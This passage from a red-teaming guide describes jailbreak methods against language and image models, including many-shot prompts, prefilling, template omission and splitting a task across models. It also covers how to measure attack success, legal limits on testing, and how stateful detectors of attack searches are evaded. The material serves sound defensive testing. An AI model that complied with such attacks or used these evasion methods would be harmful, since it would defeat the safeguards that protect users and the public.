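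A chat model has usually had safety training as well, but in a particular format. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) explains that a chat server puts the user's message into a template, which marks who is speaking and may add general guidelines. A raw completion interface can pass the user's text to the same model without the template. The model keeps its safety training, but the input looks less like the examples used to train it to refuse.

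*ChatBug* (2024) describes this as a common vulnerability, because the model is trained to use the template but users don't have to follow it. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* found that even a one-character change, such as an added space, could be enough to make a model answer a harmful request. A refusal rate measured on a chat endpoint may therefore overstate the same model's safety on a completion endpoint.

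To check whether a completion endpoint adds a template, a tester can send half of a harmless sentence. A raw endpoint will usually continue from the next word, while a chat model with a template is more likely to comment on the fragment or ask what the user wants. If the response also reports an input token count much higher than the string's own length in tokens, the server has probably added something.

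### From ordinary prefixes to harmful examples

Early tests of completion models could elicit harmful text without a harmful request. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark, took the beginnings of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, had language models continue them, and scored the results for toxicity with an automatic classifier. Models such as GPT-2 sometimes produced toxic text even after an innocuous opening. Refusal rates are of little use here because the model has no request to refuse. The main concern is that an ordinary user's writing assistant will unexpectedly produce an insult.

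An attacker who wants a specific kind of output can put examples of it in the prompt. Language models pick up patterns from their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt contains several questions with full answers and ends with a new question, the most likely continuation is another full answer.

*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024) used examples in the prompt to make base models comply with harmful requests. The researchers wrote detailed examples covering several kinds of harm, so that the model would continue a general pattern of compliance instead of copying one topic. Without such examples, base models may ramble or repeat the question. A base model can therefore seem safe when tested with plain requests because it answers badly, but become much more useful to an attacker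 after a few examples.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a single query with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. Safety training makes a handful of such examples less effective, but an attacker can add more. The basic attack needs an API, because chat products such as ChatGPT don't let users insert replies that the model never gave.

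On Claude 2.0, five examples never worked on requests involving violence, deception and similar harms, while 256 worked consistently. In a separate test for malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to elicit them from all five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The rate of harmful responses was still rising at inputs of nearly 70,000 tokens.

They found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

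−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how unlikely the harmful answer is, averaged over many questions, so a lower value means a more successful attack. C sets the initial difficulty, α sets how quickly extra examples reduce it, and K is the limit the value approaches as n grows.

If, for illustration, the harmful answer is a single word and C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, its probability is about 2% after four examples, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. An attack that seems ineffective with a few examples can therefore succeed with a few hundred, and a tester who measures probabilities can detect the trend before any attempt succeeds.

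Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but it did not reduce α. With the illustrative numbers above, if C doubled, the attacker would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer, but the attack would still be possible. Training models specifically to resist many-shot attacks also failed to prevent harmful answers once the input was long enough.

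Many-shot jailbreaking probably works because it uses the same ability that lets models learn from examples in ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the research, reports a very similar trend for harmless tasks. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally learned faster from the examples, so the attack was more efficient against them.

The examples do not have to match the final question. When Anil and colleagues tried to elicit deceptive content, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from a mix of other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. They also swapped the labels for the two speakers, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". None of these changes substantially altered how quickly the model learned from the examples, and they seemed to make the attack more effective. A filter that looks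 only for repeated chat labels would therefore be easy to avoid.

Later studies differ on whether adding more examples always makes the attack more successful. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But *PANDAS* (2025), which tested models released after the original attack, found that success did not always rise with the number of examples. This may be because smaller models handle long inputs poorly, and because some developers may have trained their models against attacks of a particular length. *PANDAS* still reports success rates above 60% on Llama 3.1 8B with 64 examples, using an improved version of the attack.

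The order and mixture of examples also affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The harmless examples made some models more likely to comply with a harmful request and others less likely. Examples near the end had a particularly strong influence. They identify preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, as the stage that stops harmless examples from increasing compliance with harmful requests.

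Two tests with the same number of examples can give quite different results if the examples or their order differ, so a tester should keep both fixed when comparing models. The tester should also check that the whole string fits in each model's context window. Llama 2 accepts only 4,096 tokens, which limited how many examples Anil and colleagues could use in their attack on it.

### Supplying the first words of the answer

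An answer-prefix attack, also called prefilling, needs far less text. The caller writes the opening of a compliant answer, and the model continues from there. On a completion endpoint, the caller only has to end the prompt partway through the answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why a short opening can have such a large effect. It compares base models with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and the trained version 0%. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

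The trained models' refusals were highly uniform. Llama-2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base models start their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma, almost as low as the trained models' rates.

The researchers then measured how much the base and trained models' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins. In the notation of the paper, the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

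π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token. If training makes the first factor almost zero, the whole harmful answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor has hardly changed. An attacker who supplies h₁ removes the first factor and leaves only the second, which safety training may barely have affected.

Qi and colleagues suggest that this weakness comes from the training data. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so once those reliably begin with refusals, the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful start.

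### Training a model to recover

To provide that practice, the researchers trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 256 further examples, each containing a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and a refusal. In half of the training cases the model had to refuse from the start, and in the other half it had to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve its usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers.

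They then supplied the first part of a harmful answer and counted how often the model continued harmfully.

| Tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the attack's effect on the original model came from the first five tokens, and another 35 added only about 15 percentage points. The recovery training nearly eliminated this effect and reduced the model's usefulness only slightly. The new version won 49.5% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI completion model, down from 51.8%.

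However, the training and the test both used openings taken directly from harmful answers, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of opening. The gains were also smaller against an attack that adds an optimised string to the request, whose success rate on the 330 instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The success rate of an attack that varies the sampling settings, which completion endpoints often let callers adjust, fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

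Fine-tuning gave further evidence that the first tokens matter most. After ordinary training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time. When Qi and colleagues limited how much that training could change the first five tokens, the rate was 4.6%. This restriction would help a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, but a user who has downloaded the model can omit it.

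Prefilling still works despite these results. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) compared Vicuna 13B with a version that had no safety training and found that the safety training did not help against prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 strategies on much newer models and found that prefilling worked consistently against all the major open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

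Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, resisted generic openings but remained vulnerable to openings written for the specific model. A tester who tries only one standard opening could therefore conclude that a model is well defended when the opening was just poorly suited to it. *SafeThinker* (2026) proposes reasoning about risk to make safety depend less on the first few tokens.

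### Completion access in late 2026

Completion access has become less common at the largest developers. OpenAI has withdrawn its dedicated completion models and scheduled several chat models with "completions" in their names, including gpt-4-completions, for shutdown in October. Anthropic has deprecated its completion interface, and in July 2025 it retired Claude 2.0, the main target in the many-shot experiments. Companies such as DeepInfra and NanoGPT still offer hosted completion endpoints.

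Open-weight models keep the raw format widely available. Common servers such as vLLM and llama.cpp offer a chat interface that applies the template and a completion interface that passes on the caller's string. A company that hosts such a model can check inputs and outputs, or offer only the chat interface. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can avoid these controls, which leaves only the model's training as protection.

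Prefilling was also available on some chat endpoints. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for legitimate uses, such as making Claude skip introductions or answer in a particular data format. Anthropic has removed it from newer models. According to the company's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 launched without prefilling in February, as did Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also reject requests that use prefilling. The notes don't give safety as the reason, but the change blocks the simplest form of the attack.

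It does not make the underlying model better at recovering from a harmful start. A caller can still ask for an answer that begins a certain way, though the model can refuse. Anil and colleagues found that adding such a request to a many-shot attack made the attack more successful at every length they tested.

Removing prefilling also doesn't stop customers from inventing earlier replies wherever a chat API accepts them. Anthropic's newest models restrict some edits to the history. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, returns an error if a customer changes an earlier message and then sends back a record of the model's reasoning from a later turn. Anthropic describes this check only for requests that include such a record, so the API may still accept a wholly invented dialogue without one.

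## What counts as success, and how many tries to allow

Some researchers count every request that a service accepts as a successful attack, while others count only outputs that a judge considers prohibited. The number of tries behind a reported success rate also varies, from one to several hundred. Two tests of the same endpoint can therefore produce very different success rates even if its safeguards have not changed.

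### Six outcomes of one request

A request to an image endpoint can end in six ways that matter for a safety test:

- The prompt filter rejects the request, and the caller receives an error.
- The generator produces a picture, but the output filter withholds it.
- A prompt rewriter silently removes the prohibited part, and the caller receives a harmless picture.
- The generator works from the original prompt but produces a harmless picture.
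- The picture attempts the prohibited content but is too poor to serve the purpose.
- The caller receives prohibited content.

Timeouts, rate limits and malformed requests need a separate count. Treating them as blocks would make the safeguards look better than they are.

The table shows invented results for 100 harmful prompts, each sent once.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Error from the prompt filter | 40 |
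| Picture withheld by the output filter | 15 |
| Harmless picture after a silent rewrite | 12 |
| Harmless picture from the original prompt | 18 |
| Poor picture | 9 |
| Prohibited picture | 6 |

From these results, a tester could report a bypass rate of 60% (requests that passed the prompt filter), a bypass rate of 45% (requests that returned a picture) or an attack success rate of 6%. Counting the poor pictures as successes would raise the attack success rate to 15%. Vaguer prompts might raise the first bypass rate to 90% but lower the attack success rate to 3%.

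Bypassing filters is easy to confuse with a successful attack, even within one paper. Chen and colleagues tested a two-frame attack on video models and counted a success only if the service accepted the prompt and a judge found the clip unsafe. But their theoretical analysis defines the probability of success as the chance of passing the prompt filter multiplied by the chance of passing the output filter, which would count a harmless video as a success if it passed both.

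If the service hides its prompt rewrites, an outside tester can't tell whether a picture is harmless because the service changed the prompt or because the model drew it poorly. The tester should report both cases as "harmless output, cause unknown". The other endpoints have similar outcomes. A speech model may change a word as it reads, and a base model may ramble instead of answering, just as an image model may draw a poor picture.

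### Why refusal phrases are little help

Automated tests of chat models often detect refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of a reply. This usually doesn't work for image or video generators because they return no text reply. A blocked request returns an error, and a harmless picture doesn't include a refusal message, so the tester has to examine the output itself.

Searching for refusal phrases can work for audio language models, which may refuse in words. But Chen and colleagues compiled their lists of refusal openings from replies to plain requests, then used them to score all five speech attacks. This scoring could have missed refusals that a model phrased differently because of an attack.

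Error codes are more useful for the other endpoints, but a vague code may cover both policy blocks and technical faults. Sending a harmless request of similar length immediately afterwards helps tell them apart. If that request also fails, the cause is probably technical.

### Repeating a prompt

If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

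P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every prompt has a 2% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But an average of 2% could also mean that 2% of prompts always work and the rest never do. Sending every prompt 50 times would then leave the success rate at 2%.

The table adds a case between these two. All three have the same success rate on the first try.

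| How the 2% arises | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| A fifth of prompts work 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| 2% of prompts always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average success rate per try, repeated tries are most likely to succeed when every prompt has the same chance of success, and any variation between prompts lowers the overall rate. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit for repeating the same prompts with independent tries, but not for a search that revises its prompts, because later prompts may be better than earlier ones.

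The speech results from Chen and colleagues show how much real systems differ. If every attempt had the same independent chance of refusal, the share of sentences refused on all ten attempts would be the share of attempts refused, raised to the tenth power.

| Model and texts | Attempts refused | Always refused, if independent | Always refused, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio, English comments | 87.0% | 24.8% | 80.1% |
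| GPT-4o-mini-tts, English comments | 42.8% | 0.02% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio, Chinese texts | 36.1% | 0.004% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo, English comments | 9.9% | Almost 0% | 9.2% |

The attempts were not independent. About 93% of Qwen's refusals came from sentences it refused all ten times, so repeating a request would have helped an attacker very little. For GPT-4o-mini-tts, only about a third of refusals came from such sentences, and repeating the request would have got past most of the rest. A tester who sent each sentence only once could not have found this difference.

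### When a test finds nothing

A test with no successes still leaves room for a fairly high success rate. After n independent tries without a success, the highest true rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 100 tries succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent tries would have a more than 75% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 3,000 tries without a success to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

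The tries also have to represent what the tester wants to know about. One hundred repetitions of one prompt give a limit for that prompt, not for others in the same category. Trying 50 goals 20 times each produces 1,000 results, but results for the same goal tend to be similar. A common approximation for the number of independent results they are worth is

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where N is the total number of tries, m the number of tries per goal and ρ the correlation between results for the same goal. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 tries are worth about 149 independent ones. More goals with fewer tries each would give a more precise average, although the tester would learn less about persistent attackers.

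### What to report

A single "attempt" can involve many requests. In the speech study's Shuffle attack, the program could try up to 20 word orders and send each one up to ten times, so one sentence could take up to 200 requests. Conversely, one image request can return ten pictures. If each has an independent 2% chance of being prohibited, the request has an 18% chance of producing at least one prohibited picture.

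| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and moderation setting | Providers replace models and sell different levels of filtering |
| Seeds, where the endpoint accepts them | The same prompt and seed may return the same picture each time, so 50 tries are worth only one |
| Images or clips per request | More outputs give each request more chances to succeed |
| Query budget, including blocked requests | An attack that needs 200 requests is harder to carry out than one that needs two |
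| Success after 1, 10 and 50 requests | The increase shows how much persistence helps |
| Total cost and cost per success | An expensive attack may be impractical on a large scale |
| Judge, instructions and threshold | A different judge can change the result greatly |

The seed sets the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Testing a prompt with several seeds shows whether it works reliably or only happened to work with one.

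The number of tries also has to be practical. In Microsoft's three raccoon and café examples, each run took between 41 and 55 seconds. At 47 seconds each, 50 requests for each of 100 goals would take about 65 hours if the program sent them one after another. If those 5,000 requests cost $200 and produced 25 prohibited pictures, the cost per success would be $8.

Counts of harmful outputs mean little unless readers also know how widely a company tested and how it detected those outputs. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* warns that a higher count may reflect wider testing or better detection rather than a more dangerous system. A company that reported only the count could look safer by testing less.

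### How far to trust the judge

Few testers can examine every output by hand, so they usually rely on a model as judge. Its errors matter most when successes are rare. The measured success rate is

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

where p is the true share of prohibited outputs, s the share of these that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. If p is 1%, s is 90% and f is 3%, the judge reports a success rate of 3.9%, and about three-quarters of those successes are false. A tester can estimate s and f from outputs that people have labelled, then correct the rate:

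p = (q − f) / (s − f)

More tries also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless outputs about 39% of the time. An endpoint that never produced anything prohibited could therefore seem to fail on about 39% of goals when each gets 50 tries. Searching for prompts makes this worse because the search keeps the highest-scoring ones, including those whose harmless outputs the judge wrongly flags.

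Image judges need testing on generated images. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared conventional image classifiers with three vision-language models on a new set of 10,000 images labelled by people. The real images came from LAION-5B, a large collection of pictures from the web, and the generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of AI images. The two groups differed in content, and the generated images were noisier and more complex. A judge that works well on real images may therefore do worse on generated ones. Images from newer models may differ again from those in Lexica, so a tester should label fresh outputs from the target and check the judge against them.

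The tester should also ask the judge separately whether a picture matches the request and whether it violates the policy. In Microsoft's example, a model decides whether a picture matches the request, and it accepted a café as Parisian partly because the Eiffel Tower was in the background. In a safety test, a picture may match the request only loosely and still be acceptable, or it may show something prohibited that nobody requested.

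Judges can also disagree widely with each other, as Gemma 3 and Google's SafeSearch did in Ma and colleagues' tests of a commercial image API. To check a judge, human reviewers should label a random sample of the outputs it marked harmless as well as those it flagged. In the *AUTEUR* study of sound effects, people confirmed most of the successes that the automatic judges had counted, but that doesn't show how many harmful clips the judges missed.

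For video, the result also depends on how many frames the judge receives. An event lasting a tenth of a second would have a one in five chance of appearing in a sampled frame at two frames per second, the rate in the two-frame study, and a one in ten chance at one frame per second. If a single unsafe frame is enough to count the whole clip as harmful, more frames also create more chances for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless frames would flag about 10% of harmless ten-frame clips if its errors were independent. The true figure would probably be lower because neighbouring frames look alike.

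Scoring only a transcript of speech leaves out the voice, which accounted for most of Gemini 3's errors on speech in Kang and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues scored the toxicity of the words with one classifier for English and another for Chinese, so a higher score in one language does not prove that the recordings were more harmful. A low average toxicity score can also result from frequent refusals, milder wording or both, so testers should report the refusal rate beside it.

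### False refusals on harmless prompts

A safety test needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because an endpoint that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Some of the harmless prompts should resemble harmful ones, which for a violence filter might mean describing a surgeon's instruments, a stage fight or a painting of a historical battle.

The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks. Testers should separately count harmless requests that the system accepts but changes, such as a request for a battle painting that produces a peaceful landscape. The user doesn't get what they asked for, and a test that checks only for errors would miss these cases.

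Even a small false-refusal rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and that a filter blocks 95% of these but also 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm and on whether users can appeal or rephrase. Ye and colleagues' strictest check rejected almost nine in ten harmless split requests, and few customers would pay for an image editor that used it.

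### Outputs that a tester may not lawfully create

Some outputs are illegal to create or possess even in a test, so a tester has to find out what the law allows before sending the first request. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, and the rules differ between countries.

The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal in the UK, even if AI generated them. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were legally unable to test, or faced serious legal risk if they tested, whether a model could produce abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. They therefore could not confirm that their safeguards worked.

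The 2026 Act allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to create a defence for authorised testers. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no protection under it until Parliament approves regulations setting out the defence and they each receive authorisation. The government may attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), a group will work to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support researchers who could find the testing distressing.

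The defence can cover offences beyond those involving pictures of children, including publishing obscene material, creating a fake intimate image of an adult, and possessing written guidance on abusing children. The limits therefore matter for text completion as well as images and video. The defence can also cover requesting a fake intimate image of an adult, so a tester may still be liable even if the filter blocked the request.

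Providers have their own reason to test. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, including one offered as a service. The offence depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that the provider made or supplied the generator for that use. Providers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from creating such images without consent. Test records could help to prove this, if the tests were lawful.

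US law is less clear. Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the constitution protects some AI-generated abuse material as speech but not all of it, and that faked pornographic images of teenage girls are among the unprotected kinds. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* notes that one federal law covers computer-generated images if they are legally obscene, even if no real child exists. A tester can hardly know in advance whether a picture will be lawful. Pfefferkorn adds that platforms will report all such material, lawful or not. An outside tester could therefore be investigated.

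Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research that recommends a safe harbor to let companies test their models for such material without fear of prosecution. In an opinion article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argues that current US law discourages companies from testing because it doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can also risk criminal liability for providing a model that others misuse.

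In the European Union, bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Testers there should get legal advice on the bans and on national criminal law, and should not assume that a research purpose is a defence.

Outside testers also need the provider's permission to generate content that is legal but violates its usage policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that a provider can close an account or take legal action if someone breaks this policy, and proposes legal protection for good-faith research. This would remove one obstacle, but generating an illegal image would still be illegal even with the provider's permission.

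### Substitutes for unlawful outputs

Without authorisation, testers can still examine parts of the system separately. A provider can disconnect the generator and run only the prompt filter, so no image is produced. Lawyers should approve the prompts first, since some requests may themselves be offences. This test measures how often the filter blocks requests, but not what the generator would have produced.

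Two tests of the output filter need only lawful material. One checks whether the filter recognises sexual content involving invented adults, and the other checks whether it estimates age correctly in ordinary pictures of clothed people. A poor result on either test reveals a weakness, but good results on both don't prove that the filter would recognise child sexual abuse material. Where the law allows, an organisation legally permitted to hold such material can run the filter on its own systems and give the provider only the scores.

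To measure resistance to a search, a provider can temporarily prohibit something harmless, such as umbrellas, and apply the same kinds of filter to it. The attack program can then use its full query budget without risk of creating illegal material. The result shows how well the layers together resist repeated tries, but not how accurate the real child-safety filter is, because the provider may have trained that filter on different data and set it more strictly.

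Unlawful content may still appear by accident during another test. The tester should agree with lawyers beforehand on how to stop the program, restrict access and report the material, because saving or sharing an image as evidence could itself be an offence.

### A test plan by endpoint

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues drew on tests of more than 100 Microsoft products. They recommend starting with the harm a product could cause and working backwards to how someone might cause it. They also found that simple techniques often work as well as attacks that use a model's internals, and sometimes better. A sensible plan therefore begins with plain requests and uses more elaborate methods only for the goals those requests fail to achieve.

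| Endpoint | Plain requests | Single-request attacks | Search | Artefact chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Direct prompts at each moderation setting | Rewording, split scenes, text inside the picture | Revise prompts using errors and picture scores | Edits of returned pictures, including instructions written on them |
| Video | Direct prompts, with the soundtrack checked | Several scenes, before-and-after descriptions, sound cues | Revise one scene at a time | Still pictures turned into clips; remixes and extensions, if available |
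| Speech | Harmful texts read aloud; consent checks with a colleague's recordings | Changed word order | Try other word orders | Separate recordings joined together |
| Text completion | Direct requests and ordinary sentence openings | Invented dialogues, many examples, supplied first words | Revise the examples and openings for the model | Real answers pasted into the next prompt |

Plain requests might get five tries per goal, with harmless counterparts tested in the same run. Requests in the next stages should count toward the same query budget. If those stages cover only the goals that plain requests failed to achieve, the report should give both the success rate on those goals and the combined rate for the full set. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a result on the hardest goals for the overall risk.

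A model's abilities should guide the choice of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that encoded instructions are usually a waste of time on a model too small to decode them. So is a long flattened conversation if the image model's text encoder cuts off the end. In another of their tests, a vision-language model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared on a picture. An endpoint that accepts image uploads therefore needs tests of both text and image inputs.

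The tests should run against the complete product, with its filters and rewriter, because attackers will face the same layers. Testing the generator alone also helps identify which layer stopped an attack. Human testers should also have time to explore without a script, since a fixed set of prompts covers only the harms its designers had in mind.

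## What a provider can see across separate requests

The provider runs the whole service, so it can compare separate requests even though the generator never receives the earlier ones. A filter that checks one request at a time cannot detect that the fiftieth prompt in a search is a variant of the first.

### Controls outside the model

| Control | What it can do | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
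| Similarity check within an account | Find reworded versions of an earlier request | Several accounts, or no stored requests |
| Similarity check across accounts | Find the same search under different names | Harmless users who ask for similar things |
| Rate limit | Slow a long search | Attacks that need only a few requests |
| Strikes and bans | Make each refusal costly | Cheap new accounts |
| Identity check | Make new accounts expensive and link them to a person | Stolen access to someone else's account |
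| Retained logs | Support an investigation afterwards | Contracts that forbid retention |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats a series of refused prompts with similar meanings as a strong sign that someone is searching for a jailbreak. But checking only refused prompts would miss many failed attempts to jailbreak an image generator, because those attempts pass the filter and return a harmless picture.

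A provider can detect some abuse from total counts, without linking accounts. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* cites news estimates, taken from a Canadian privacy investigation, that Grok was producing more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour by 8 January 2026. The privacy commissioner declined to settle on an exact number, but a company that counts the results from its filters and classifiers should easily notice even a much smaller surge.

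### Lessons from image classifiers

Most research on detecting attacks across requests concerns image classifiers, which label pictures instead of making them. An adversarial example is a picture with a small change that causes a classifier to give the wrong label. An attacker without access to the model's weights can find one by sending thousands of slightly different versions of a picture and recording the answers.

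*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of each account's queries. A neural network converts every picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The detector calculates the average distance between a new picture and the 50 closest ones in the account's history. If that average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of the ordinary pictures in their training set.

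The measure of the defence was the number of times it detected an attack before the attack succeeded. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so this is also the number of accounts the attack uses up.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, with a network that disguises each picture | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

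The detector needed 50 earlier pictures before it could trigger, and it could start a new history after each detection. It triggered about once every 51 queries on the unmodified attacks, almost the maximum rate for this design, and about once every 138 queries on the disguised attack.

Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows when detection is near and sends harmless pictures to push the suspicious ones out of the provider's query history. They estimated that keeping the last 10,000 queries would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

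*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers have many accounts. Its system reduces each picture to a fingerprint, a small set of codes computed from its pixels, and compares it with recent fingerprints from all users. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it had detected, no attack succeeded, and switching accounts did not help. The provider clears the stored fingerprints every day or two to save space.

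These results did not hold against attackers who studied the defence. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses rejections to estimate how similar two queries can be before the system reacts. It then keeps later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Against four defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 proposal, success rose from almost 0% for the best defence to almost 100% on several datasets.

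Blacklight still works well against attackers who do not adapt. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), it detected one competing attack 95% of the time and the others every time. The paper reports that a randomised version of its own attack evaded Blacklight.

### From classifiers to generators

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original picture, so the attacker's queries resemble each other, but prompts for a generator don't have to. In the umbrella example, the blocked prompt and the successful one describe the same object in different words, so the provider would have to compare their meanings. It could also compare the generated pictures, including those the output filter withheld from the attacker.

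Attacks on generators can also be very short. TYPO averaged fewer than three requests per goal on GPT-Image-2, so a detector that waits for 50 similar queries would rarely act in time. A detector that reacted to the third similar prompt would flag many ordinary customers, who often reword a prompt until they get the picture they want. Harmless queries can also trigger false alarms for classifiers, though on a smaller scale. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a series of stills from a security camera may look like an attack.

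If the attacker develops the prompt on another service, a detector also has no sequence of queries to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for attacks prepared entirely offline.

The speech study includes one small test on generators, where combining a user's consecutive requests helped catch sentences requested in pieces. Sending the pieces from different accounts would probably defeat this check. The larger recent tests use text models and focus on this problem of harmful results assembled from harmless parts.

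### Harmless parts, harmful result

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how attackers can divide a task between two models without having to jailbreak either. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part to a capable, well-protected model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model with few restrictions.

In the image experiment, the researchers tried to produce realistic nude pictures of an invented person in a particular scene. DALL-E 3 drew the scene without nudity, then an editing version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 altered it. The researchers used 100 prompts for each of three kinds of scene. They labelled the pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method produced each one. They counted a picture only if it was high quality, showed the right activity and contained nudity.

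| Scene | DALL-E 3 alone | Stable Diffusion alone, one step | Stable Diffusion alone, two steps | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities | 0% | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| Unrealistic settings | 0% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Yoga on a beach | 1% | 0% | 12% | 54% |

The fourth column separates the effect of splitting the task from that of using a better model for the first part. Splitting helped with the yoga scenes, but most of the gain came from using DALL-E 3, the better model. DALL-E 3's logs would contain only requests for pictures of clothed people, and the attacker could make the harmful edit on their own computer, where no provider could monitor it.

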